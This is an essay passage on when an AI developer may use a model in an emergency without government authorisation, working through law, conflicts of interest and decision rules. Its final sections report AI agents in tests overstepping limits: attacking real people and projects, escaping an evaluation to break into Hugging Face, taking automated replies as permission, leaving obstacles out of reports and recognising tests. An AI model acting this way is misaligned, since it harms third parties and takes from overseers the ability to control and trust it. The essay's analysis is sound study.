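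His argument about reliability resembles a manufacturer's warning, which Anthropic was well placed to give. His argument about surveillance is largely a political judgement about what the law should forbid, and building the model gave the company no special standing to make that judgement for the country. But a supplier doesn't need such standing to refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong.

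A Kantian could therefore defend Anthropic's refusal and still condemn the hospital repair. The company is deciding what to do with its own product, whereas the repair changes what happens to other people's machines and patients. The difference shrinks when a customer can't get what it needs elsewhere, because refusing then gives the supplier power over it, but Hegseth himself said the department had many other suppliers.

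The courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the department was free to choose its suppliers, but that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because a few days before the ban Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and after the ban the department kept negotiating a contract with it.

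On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, while the dissenting judge thought the statute required malice on Anthropic's part. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, reports that the majority attributed the designation to failed contract negotiations and found no causal link to Anthropic's public criticism. Governments, like developers, can claim that there was no time, and the majority excused the lack of advance process on grounds of urgency, noting that war with Iran began within days. Judge Lin had found no urgency that would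 justify it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

Neither court decided whether companies or governments should set the limits on military AI. Judge Lin's findings support the reply that public authorities can behave badly enough to lose some of their claim to deference, although the D.C. Circuit's majority saw the same events differently. Anthropic's conduct is a fair model for a company in that position. It argued, offered to leave and went to court. But it had months to do this, which a developer would not have if patients were dying tonight.

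The dispute may also make developers less willing to ask for authorisation. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. After seeing this and then the directive of June 2026, a developer might hesitate to tell officials about a powerful unreleased model. Developers still have a duty to call the ministry, but a government that wants those calls has to let them disagree without punishing them.

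### Conflicts of interest

Lacking authority and having a conflict of interest are separate problems. A charity with nothing to gain from the repair would still lack authority, while a minister who owned shares in the developer would have authority but also a conflict of interest. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as patients' welfare. The conflict exists even if the person resists the secondary interest, because outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

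The developer in the hospital case would gain prestige from a famous rescue. It may also gain new business, because hospitals may need to hire it to maintain software that its model has rewritten. If it knows that a competitor's model would do the job better, it ought to tell the ministry, but it would then be giving up valuable publicity. Competition also puts pressure on cautious companies. Wroe notes that OpenAI signed a defence contract as Anthropic lost its place, while claiming to have the same safeguards Anthropic had asked for.

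Limited liability can also make shareholders more willing to take risks. If the repair backfires and kills 5,000 people, they normally lose no more than they paid for their shares, but there is no such limit on what they can gain if it succeeds. A company close to bankruptcy has the least to lose from risking other people's lives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not patients.

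A well-known company may act carefully because it wants to protect its reputation. But if a deployment goes wrong, that also gives it a reason to describe what happened as vaguely as it can.

These interests don't always favour acting. A company that fears lawsuits, or is about to sell shares to the public, may withhold a useful model while people die. Companies also sometimes act against their commercial interests. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic gave evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and it still kept its two restrictions. A cynic would say that a reputation for principle also attracts customers and staff. Outsiders can't tell which motive prevailed, so it would be unwise to let a company act because its character seems good.

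A company can reduce its conflict of interest by itself, though not its lack of authority. It could promise in advance that for several years it will sell nothing to the hospitals it rescues. More importantly, it could have people with no stake in the company estimate the chance of a backfire, since a modest error there can reverse the decision. If that chance were 25% rather than 10%, and the chance of success were still 60%, the repair would on average save 1,200 people and kill 1,250. An engineer could honestly make an error that large by choosing the more hopeful of two plausible estimates.

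## How grave must the harm be, and how likely the success?

Urgency and good intentions can't settle whether to act, because so much depends on the chance of a backfire. A developer needs to know how grave the threatened harm must be and how likely its model must be to prevent it. There seem to be no official numbers for that decision, but a company, a legislature and an international commission have set thresholds for related purposes.

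### Severity thresholds already in use

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a public set of safety commitments, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The definition covered only damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic used it to decide when its own models needed stricter safeguards or a pause in development. It therefore describes harm that a developer should avoid causing, which is different from harm grave enough to justify a rescue. In the hospital case, the 5,000 deaths from a backfire would count as a catastrophe. The 2,000 deaths from the hostile program would count only if an AI model had directly caused them.

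The same policy had an emergency clause with a far higher bar. Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. It promised to make its case publicly as far as possible and to loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, so a developer could not cite the clause as a precedent for acting alone.

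Anthropic no longer uses the 2023 numbers. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 2,000 patients probably wouldn't fit that description.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, but the statute sets a much lower threshold. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model escaping control, giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,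 or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

The definition determines which risks a large developer must assess and disclose. Writing an assessment is a small burden, so a low threshold makes sense there. The same threshold would be much too low for permitting private actors to enter strangers' computers, since an attack on one large hospital might meet it.

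The repair might also fall under the definition. A 10% chance of 5,000 deaths is clearly material, and if the model entered the hospitals' systems with nobody supervising it, a prosecutor could call that a cyberattack. A large developer that planned for such a repair would then have to address it in its published framework. The statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the same operation could fall outside the definition if a federal agency carried it out.

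*The Responsibility to Protect*, a report published by the Canadian research funder IDRC, sets the threshold for military intervention at "large scale loss of life". It gives no number because the commissioners expected disagreement about only a few marginal cases. That may be good enough for governments, which can argue about a case before they send troops. But a company deciding alone has nobody to argue with, and will probably conclude that its own case clearly meets the threshold.

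Unlike the commission's threshold, those in SB 53 and the 2023 policy also include monetary losses. There might be a good case for emergency use of a model that could stop a $10 billion theft without endangering anyone. The case would be very poor if using the model carried a 10% chance of killing patients.

### The decision rule

A severity threshold is based only on the size of the harm. A decision to deploy also depends on the chance of preventing that harm and the risk of causing more.

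Let H be the number of deaths the model prevents if it succeeds, and p the chance that it succeeds. Let C be the number of further deaths if it backfires, and q the chance that it backfires.

1. On average, deploying the model prevents p × H deaths.
2. On average, it causes q × C deaths.
3. So, compared with doing nothing, acting now is worth pH − qC lives.

In the hospital case this is 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 5,000, or 700 lives. The 30% chance that the model has no effect doesn't change the total.

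The rule also sets a minimum chance of success. If the risk of a backfire stays the same, p must exceed qC/H, which is 500/2,000, or 25%. A remedy that will probably fail can therefore still be worth trying. If p is instead held at 60%, the chance of a backfire must be below 24%.

H should include only the deaths that would occur without the model. If the hospitals' own engineers would save 500 of the 2,000 patients anyway, H is 1,500. The repair is then worth 400 lives on average, and it needs a 33% chance of success to beat doing nothing. In a fast-moving attack, a developer could easily rely on the most alarming forecast of the death toll and forget that other people are working on the problem.

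The average of 700 lives saved also does not show how widely the results vary. The repair would save 2,000 people, change nothing, or leave 7,000 dead. A ministry that cared most about avoiding the worst outcome might refuse, even if it accepted every figure.

### What waiting is worth

The developer can also wait for the ministry's answer. Suppose the ministry says yes, but a tenth of the harm occurs during those 12 hours. Engineers use the time to cut the chance of a backfire to 4%, and the chance of success stays at 60%. Waiting then saves 0.6 × 1,800 − 0.04 × 5,000, or 880 lives on average, which is 180 more than acting now. This is because the safer repair saves 300 lives on average, while the delay loses 120.

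The 300 stays fixed however quickly the attack kills, but the loss from delay is 1,200 multiplied by the share of the harm that falls during the wait. Acting first is better only if that share is more than a quarter. If the deaths came at a steady rate, more than a quarter of them would fall within the 12-hour wait only if the attack lasted less than two days. Acting first would therefore be better in an attack that lasted a day, but not in one that killed the same number over a week.

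The table shows how far the answer depends on these assumptions. Each figure is the average number of lives saved compared with doing nothing.

| What happens during the 12 hours | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the harm occurs, and the chance of a backfire falls to 4% | 700 | 880 |
| A quarter of the harm occurs, and the chance of a backfire falls to 4% | 700 | 700 |
| Half of the harm occurs, and the chance of a backfire falls to 4% | 700 | 400 |
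| A tenth of the harm occurs, the chance of a backfire falls to 4%, but the chance of success falls to 50% | 700 | 700 |
| A tenth of the harm occurs, and the chance of a backfire stays at 10% | 700 | 580 |

The last row matters because waiting saves lives only if someone uses the time. If the engineers cannot test the model on hospital equipment, the delay leads to 120 deaths and gains only the ministry's permission. That permission has value in itself, which this calculation leaves out.

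Waiting also keeps open the option of not deploying at all. Tests might show that the model disables a common type of ventilator in a way nobody can fix that night. A developer that waited could then cancel the repair, instead of finding out from hospitals after deployment.

The case for waiting is weaker if the ministry might refuse. If a refusal means that nobody uses the model, and the developer puts the chance of refusal at just over a fifth, the average value of waiting drops below 700 and acting first looks better. A developer could then use its low opinion of officials as a reason not to ask them. But this calculation assumes that every refusal is a mistake. The ministry may know about equipment that the developer has never seen, and if it refuses mainly when the model would have backfired, its refusals save lives.

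### Harm done and harm allowed

So far this section has counted a death the developer causes the same as one it fails to prevent. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, usually reject this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses the standard example of a hidden nuclear device that will kill many people unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist forbids the torture whether the device would kill ten people or a million.

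Threshold deontology is less severe. It holds that the prohibition applies even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm, but gives way once the consequences of obeying it are bad enough. The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. According to Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore holds that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that at some larger number of lives the same act becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory.

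Alexander objects that any such number is arbitrary. If the threshold for torture is 1,000 lives, why not 900 or 2,000? He also points out that when the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may become permissible to drag another person into danger, because torture to save them all would then be permitted. Similarly, if a developer could act only when an attack was expected to kill at least 2,000 people, and the expected toll was 1,999, it could reach the threshold by failing to warn one more ward.

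Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that the threshold is part of the theory itself. In his view, the more stringent obligation always takes priority, which is the obligation not to harm when few lives are at stake and the obligation to prevent disaster when very many are. This explains well why there should be a threshold, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies, so part of Alexander's objection remains unanswered.

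Legislators often set somewhat arbitrary thresholds. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 put the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. By September, the Assembly's analysis put it at more than 50. Neither number is uniquely correct, but once the legislature has chosen one, the same rule applies to everyone. A company that sets its own threshold during an emergency can choose one that its plan will meet.

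Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs a better result to justify it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, stepping on a baby needs a better result than stepping on a snail. The encyclopedia adds that this version may give the same verdicts as a theory that judges acts by their consequences but gives extra weight to the harm an agent does. If it does, the view is easy to add to the decision rule.

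Suppose a death the developer causes counts k times as much as one it allows. Acting now is then worth pH − kqC, or 1,200 − 500k. This is positive only when k is below 2.4. Someone who thinks causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one must therefore reject the immediate repair.

The same person could accept the repair after the wait. If a tenth of the harm falls during the 12 hours, waiting is worth 1,080 − 200k, which is positive until k reaches 5.4. A higher k also strengthens the case for waiting when both options are open. With k at 2, acting first is better only if more than half of the harm would fall during the wait, up from a quarter.

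It is hard to say what k should be. Most people would turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, which suggests a weight below five in that case. Most would also forbid a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five, which suggests a much higher weight when the victim's death is the means of rescue. The hospital repair is closer to the trolley, because the developer doesn't need anyone to die. But the outcomes in the trolley and surgeon cases are certain, so these cases are a weak guide to a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, argue that tests built on certainly killing one person to certainly save five have oversimplified how ordinary people judge.

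An absolutist might refuse to weigh the deaths at all, but would still have to say when a risk of causing them makes an act wrong. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. If any chance of breaking an absolute rule makes an act wrong, almost every act is wrong. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to break the rule, the rule almost never applies. If an act is wrong only when the risk exceeds some threshold, two acts can each be permissible while doing both is forbidden, because their combined risk exceeds the threshold.

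Suppose the cut-off is a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Two independent repairs with an 8% chance each would both pass, but together they have about a 15% chance of causing one. A developer could therefore get round the cut-off by splitting one dangerous operation into two. To prevent this, the cut-off should apply to the whole operation, and perhaps to everything the developer does under the same emergency policy. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, also doubts that anyone can explain why a probability cut-off should have one value rather than another. Weighting by k avoids the splitting problem, because the expected harms of separate repairs add up.

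### Tiny chances of vast harms

A rule based on averages can give enormous weight to outcomes that will almost certainly never happen. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The average death toll is 8,000, and it rises to ten billion if the estimate includes 10¹⁶ possible future people. Häggström takes the first figure very seriously, but he isn't prepared to forbid such a risk because of the second alone. He thinks that reasoning is too close to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives.

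In an emergency, either side can use this kind of argument. A developer could claim a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing human extinction. That equals 80,000 expected lives saved, far more than the 500 expected deaths from a backfire. An opponent of the hospital repair could answer that releasing a powerful model into strangers' networks has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction. That adds 800 expected deaths and turns an expected gain of 700 lives into a loss of 100. The verdict would then depend on whether the chance is one in ten million or one in a billion, which nobody can tell.

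A low probability of success isn't a problem in itself. A firefighter may sensibly search a burning house that is probably empty. If 200 realistic trials showed that a harmless remedy worked 5% of the time, and a million lives were at stake, it would be foolish not to try it. The one-in-100,000 claim is a problem because nothing supports it. Rather than ignore small chances, as the test of reasonable prospects does in intervention doctrine, it would be better to require the developer to explain how the model would prevent the harm and to point to something the developer has observed that supports the estimate.

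Risks also accumulate when they are taken repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the greatest risk of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström therefore warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

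The risk from emergency repairs also adds up. After seven repairs like the one in the hospital case, the chance of at least one backfire is slightly over half. But the seven would also save 4,900 lives on average, so a society might reasonably accept them. Gains from other occasions could not make up for an extinction. The rule is therefore much more useful for grave but limited harms than for claims about the end of humanity.

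### Estimates from the party that wants to act

The developer supplies all four numbers in the rule, so its conflict of interest can affect the other three as well as the chance of a backfire. If the true chance of success is 40% rather than 60%, and the true chance of a backfire is 20% rather than 10%, the repair causes, on average, 200 more deaths than it prevents.

Häggström describes a case in which the people estimating a risk worked on the project that posed it. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them examined the question and thought it very unlikely. Their written report, dated 1946, after the test had gone ahead, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". They were right, but people who might have wanted a second opinion before the test had no chance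 to ask for one.

Häggström concludes that AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a model. In an emergency, developers may be unable to do this within hours, especially since p and q are hard to measure even without time pressure. They can also fairly reply that officials have interests of their own. A minister may expect more blame for 5,000 deaths after approving deployment than for 2,000 after deciding to wait, and may therefore overstate the chance of a backfire.

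A safety margin would help, though it can't remove the bias. For instance, the developer could halve its estimate of success, double its estimate of a backfire, and go ahead only if it still expects to save more lives than it loses. The immediate hospital repair fails this test, at 0.3 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 5,000, a loss of 400 lives. The repair after the wait passes, at 0.3 × 1,800 − 0.08 × 5,000, a gain of 140. But if the original estimates were right and nobody could wait, the test would block a repair that would save a net 700 lives on average. A developer that anticipates the test could also get around it by adjusting its estimates in advance.

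An outside estimate would be better than a margin, but it may be hard to get. The IDRC report says that an impartial and universally respected body should ideally judge how grave a crisis is. People often suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross to the commissioners, but it was absolutely unwilling, because it has to stay out of political decisions to be able to work anywhere. A testing laboratory might be just as reluctant to approve a hospital repair at midnight. A developer that wants an independent estimate should hire the estimators long before it needs them, and give them access to the model and to hospital equipment. Independent estimates matter even more if several developers have similar models, since the most optimistic developer may be the one that acts.

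### People who bear the risk and gain nothing

An average saving of 700 lives does not show who benefits and who is harmed. Suppose the infected hospitals have 20,000 patients, each with a 10% chance of dying in the attack. If a backfire would kill only patients in those same hospitals, the immediate repair lowers each patient's risk of death to 6.5%, so every patient has a selfish reason to agree to it.

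Now suppose a backfire would instead kill patients in hospitals that the hostile program would never have reached, and that these hospitals have 100,000 patients. The repair lowers the risk in the infected hospitals to 4%, but raises each patient's risk in the others from zero to 0.5%. It still saves 700 lives on average, but most of the people the developer has endangered don't benefit from the repair.

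Some philosophers would object to adding up deaths at all. John Taurek argued that two deaths are not twice as bad as one, because each person suffers only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a serious drawback of this view. If deaths don't add up, there is no more reason to turn a trolley towards one person than towards five, a conclusion that hardly anyone running an emergency service could accept.

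A more modest approach compares the complaints individuals could make. A patient in an infected hospital could complain that her risk is six percentage points higher without the repair. A patient in an untouched hospital could complain that the repair raises his risk by half a point. Her complaint is much larger, which favours the repair. But she is complaining that a stranger didn't help her, while he is complaining that a stranger put him in danger. Anyone who sets k above one will think his complaint deserves more weight relative to its size.

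Asking everyone affected for consent is impractical. Häggström contrasts AI companies with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, but at least asks his passengers first. He accepts, however, that medical informed consent doesn't transfer well to projects that affect millions. Such projects would stop if each person had a veto, and anything less would leave some people unable to opt out. He calls for democratic consent instead.

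In an emergency, people would have to give that consent beforehand, by agreeing to a general rule. Before an attack, none of the 120,000 patients knows whose hospital it will hit. On the stated figures, a rule that allowed the repair would lower each person's risk from about 1.7% to 1.1%, so everyone would have a reason to vote for it. This is a strong argument for passing such a law, but a much weaker one for a developer that acts without it, because the patients never had a chance to examine the figures or insist on conditions.

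### A fixed floor or a sliding scale?

A legislature could set a fixed floor, such as 1,000 expected deaths, below which no private developer may act without authorisation. Or it could use a sliding scale, which can give the opposite answer in the same case. This would require the benefit to outweigh the possible harm by a margin that grows with the seriousness of the rule the developer would break.

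Suppose an attack will kill 900 people, and a model has a 90% chance of stopping it and a 1% chance of killing 50. Deploying the model would save about 810 lives on average and take 0.5, but a floor of 1,000 deaths would forbid it. If the attack will instead kill 1,000 people and the model has the same odds as in the hospital case, deploying it would save 600 lives on average and take 500. The floor would allow this, although any k above 1.2 would rule it out. The sliding scale is clearly a better way of weighing consequences.

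Gentler methods need less justification. The IDRC report sets a high bar for military intervention but a lower one for political, economic and judicial measures. Similarly, a developer would need a far less serious emergency to justify restarting a stranger's web server than rewriting the software that runs a ventilator.

A floor is also simpler to apply, because it takes one estimate, while the sliding scale takes four, all from the developer, plus a judgement about k. Outsiders can check a forecast of deaths from the attack more easily than a forecast of what an unreleased model will do. A floor also keeps private action rare. Small emergencies happen constantly, and if any positive balance were enough, companies could be entering other people's machines every week.

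These advantages suggest using the floor to decide whether a developer may consider acting first, and the sliding scale to decide whether a particular deployment is good enough. But the floor raises Alexander's problem of the person dragged into danger, because a developer just short of it would gain by letting the emergency grow. The floor should therefore count only deaths that the developer could not prevent through warnings or lawful help. The patients in the ward that the developer chose not to warn would then not count towards the 2,000.

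## Can a developer predict what its system will do?

In the hospital case, the model has a 60% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of backfiring. A real developer would have to estimate such figures from tests of whether its model can do the repair and whether it will follow its instructions while doing so.

### Finding and repairing flaws

The clearest public figures on how well AI repairs software flaws come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code, and seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and patch them without human help. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams together found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), and a patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA elsewhere gives the shares as 86% and 68%, which would fit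 the same counts out of 63 flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, entrants found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java, a common programming language, but none of the six in C. These are small numbers, but the C result matters to a hospital because programmers use C for much of the software in operating systems and devices.

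The contest's 61% and the hospital case's 60% measure different things, so the first does not support the second. The contest figure is the share of flaws that at least one of seven teams patched, so a single system may have done much worse. The hospital figure is the chance that a whole operation succeeds. If the hostile program spread through three flaws, and a model had an independent 61% chance of patching each, the model would patch all three only 23% of the time.

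The contest also left out much of what fixing software in a working hospital involves. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* says the final took place in a "sandboxed, manufactured environment", and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* says the systems patched source code, the text programmers write to create software. Someone still has to build the corrected code into a working program and install it on machines in use, some of which only the manufacturer can update.

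Models have improved greatly since then, but the prominent results from 2026 concern finding and exploiting flaws. The security company Irregular tests models on real software with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, though most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved. OpenAI says that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra again did far better than Sol.

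A model that understands software this well is probably also better at repairing it. It is hard to say how much better, because repair can be slow even after someone has found the flaw. The PHP repair, for example, took about two months.

### Why breaking in is easier to test than repairing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures AI models' cyberattack skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports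 that by May Mythos was succeeding 6 times in 10, and about 3 times in 10 on a simulated industrial control system, but labels these figures as unconfirmed.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

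These results are impressive, but the range was easier than it sounds. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. No security team was responding to the attack, and the network had no real users or outdated leftovers. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the test did not prove AI could reliably compromise any well-defended organisation.

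Even a perfect record on a realistic range would be weak evidence of how the hospital repair would go. An attacker needs only one route that works and loses nothing when an attempt fails, whereas a repairer has to deal with every infected machine and leave each one working, and one failed attempt may stop a ventilator. Success is also easier to recognise in an attack. In Zero Energy, the model succeeded once it recovered a particular password record. A repaired hospital computer may start normally and then fail two hours later, when a nurse connects an infusion pump that nobody tested.

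The model may also take too long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, longer than the 12 hours the ministry in the hospital case needs to reply. Many hospitals are less well defended, so a run against one might take far less time, but a developer that says it can't wait for the ministry should have evidence that its model would finish within those 12 hours.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

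In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions in which a highly capable agent breaches task or oversight limits though no operator or attacker told it to.

AISI had found such incidents in its own tests that July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge, with seven models on two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,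 and the institute has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

The set-up was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. But some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

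Anthropic and AISI tested whether the agents had mistaken real people for part of the exercise by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the task. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports Anthropic's finding that the model began the attack in 83% of these replays, against 0 to 13% for three other models. The replays started from one point in one run, so 83% is not the model's attack rate in general. In the institute's version, described in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate did not fall. The model would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out, often after wrongly reasoning that the target was simulated. A developer therefore can't assume that telling such a model about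 real patients will make it careful.

In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on a pre-release version of that model. Another AI system simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach the real world, and the cyber classifiers were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) says that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

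Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer that wants its model to stop and ask must therefore have a person available to answer whenever it does.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The company gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI says that Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The company also found Astra much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in simulated office work.

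Four tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much depends on the design. The figures in the first row come from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted as exceeding limits | Sol's rate | Rate for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations, reported in July 2026 | Attempting any out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | Mythos Preview, 7.8% |
| AISI's 122 runs, July 2026 | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% (1 of 35 runs) | Mythos 5, 21% (9 of 43 runs) |
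| AISI's simulation, September 2026 | Completing an attack on out-of-scope suppliers | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% |
| OpenAI's own test, September 2026 | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra, 0% |

The tests counted different acts on different tasks, so their rates don't contradict one another. But a developer looking for a single number could honestly choose 3% or 48%. The reversal between Sol and Astra is more worrying. OpenAI based its test on an incident it already knew about, and a company can train a known fault out of a model without removing the tendency behind it. It is unclear whether that happened here. A hospital repair would be a new task for the model, so the faults that mattered might be ones nobody had thought to test for.

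### Hugging Face and the withheld model

In the July 2026 incident behind OpenAI's test, autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had got out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

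Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, because a misconfiguration had left a testing environment connected to the internet. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. In these cases, as with the faulty instructions in AISI's runs, specialists made set-up mistakes in planned tests when no patients' lives were at risk, so a team preparing a hospital repair overnight would probably make more.

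Testing can also lead a developer to hold back a model before release. In late September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Giving up the launch was a real sacrifice for a company in close competition with Anthropic. During an attack, the same decision would mean lives lost, and the developer would be under far more pressure to accept a doubtful test result.

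OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's safety report, which found that the new model behaved much like its predecessor in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes all its test results less informative. The omissions would matter on the night of the attack, because the developer would be relying partly on the model to say which machines it had repaired.

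### From test results to a night in the hospitals

AISI warns against reading its July figures as a failure rate for products on sale, because the public versions have safeguards that had been removed for the tests. That warning is right for ordinary customers, but an emergency deployment may be closer to the test conditions. The safeguards exist to block break-ins, so a developer would probably have to relax them before its model could enter a hospital's computers. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem when it analysed the July attack. Axios reports that the company used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the guardrails on American models interfered with the analysis.

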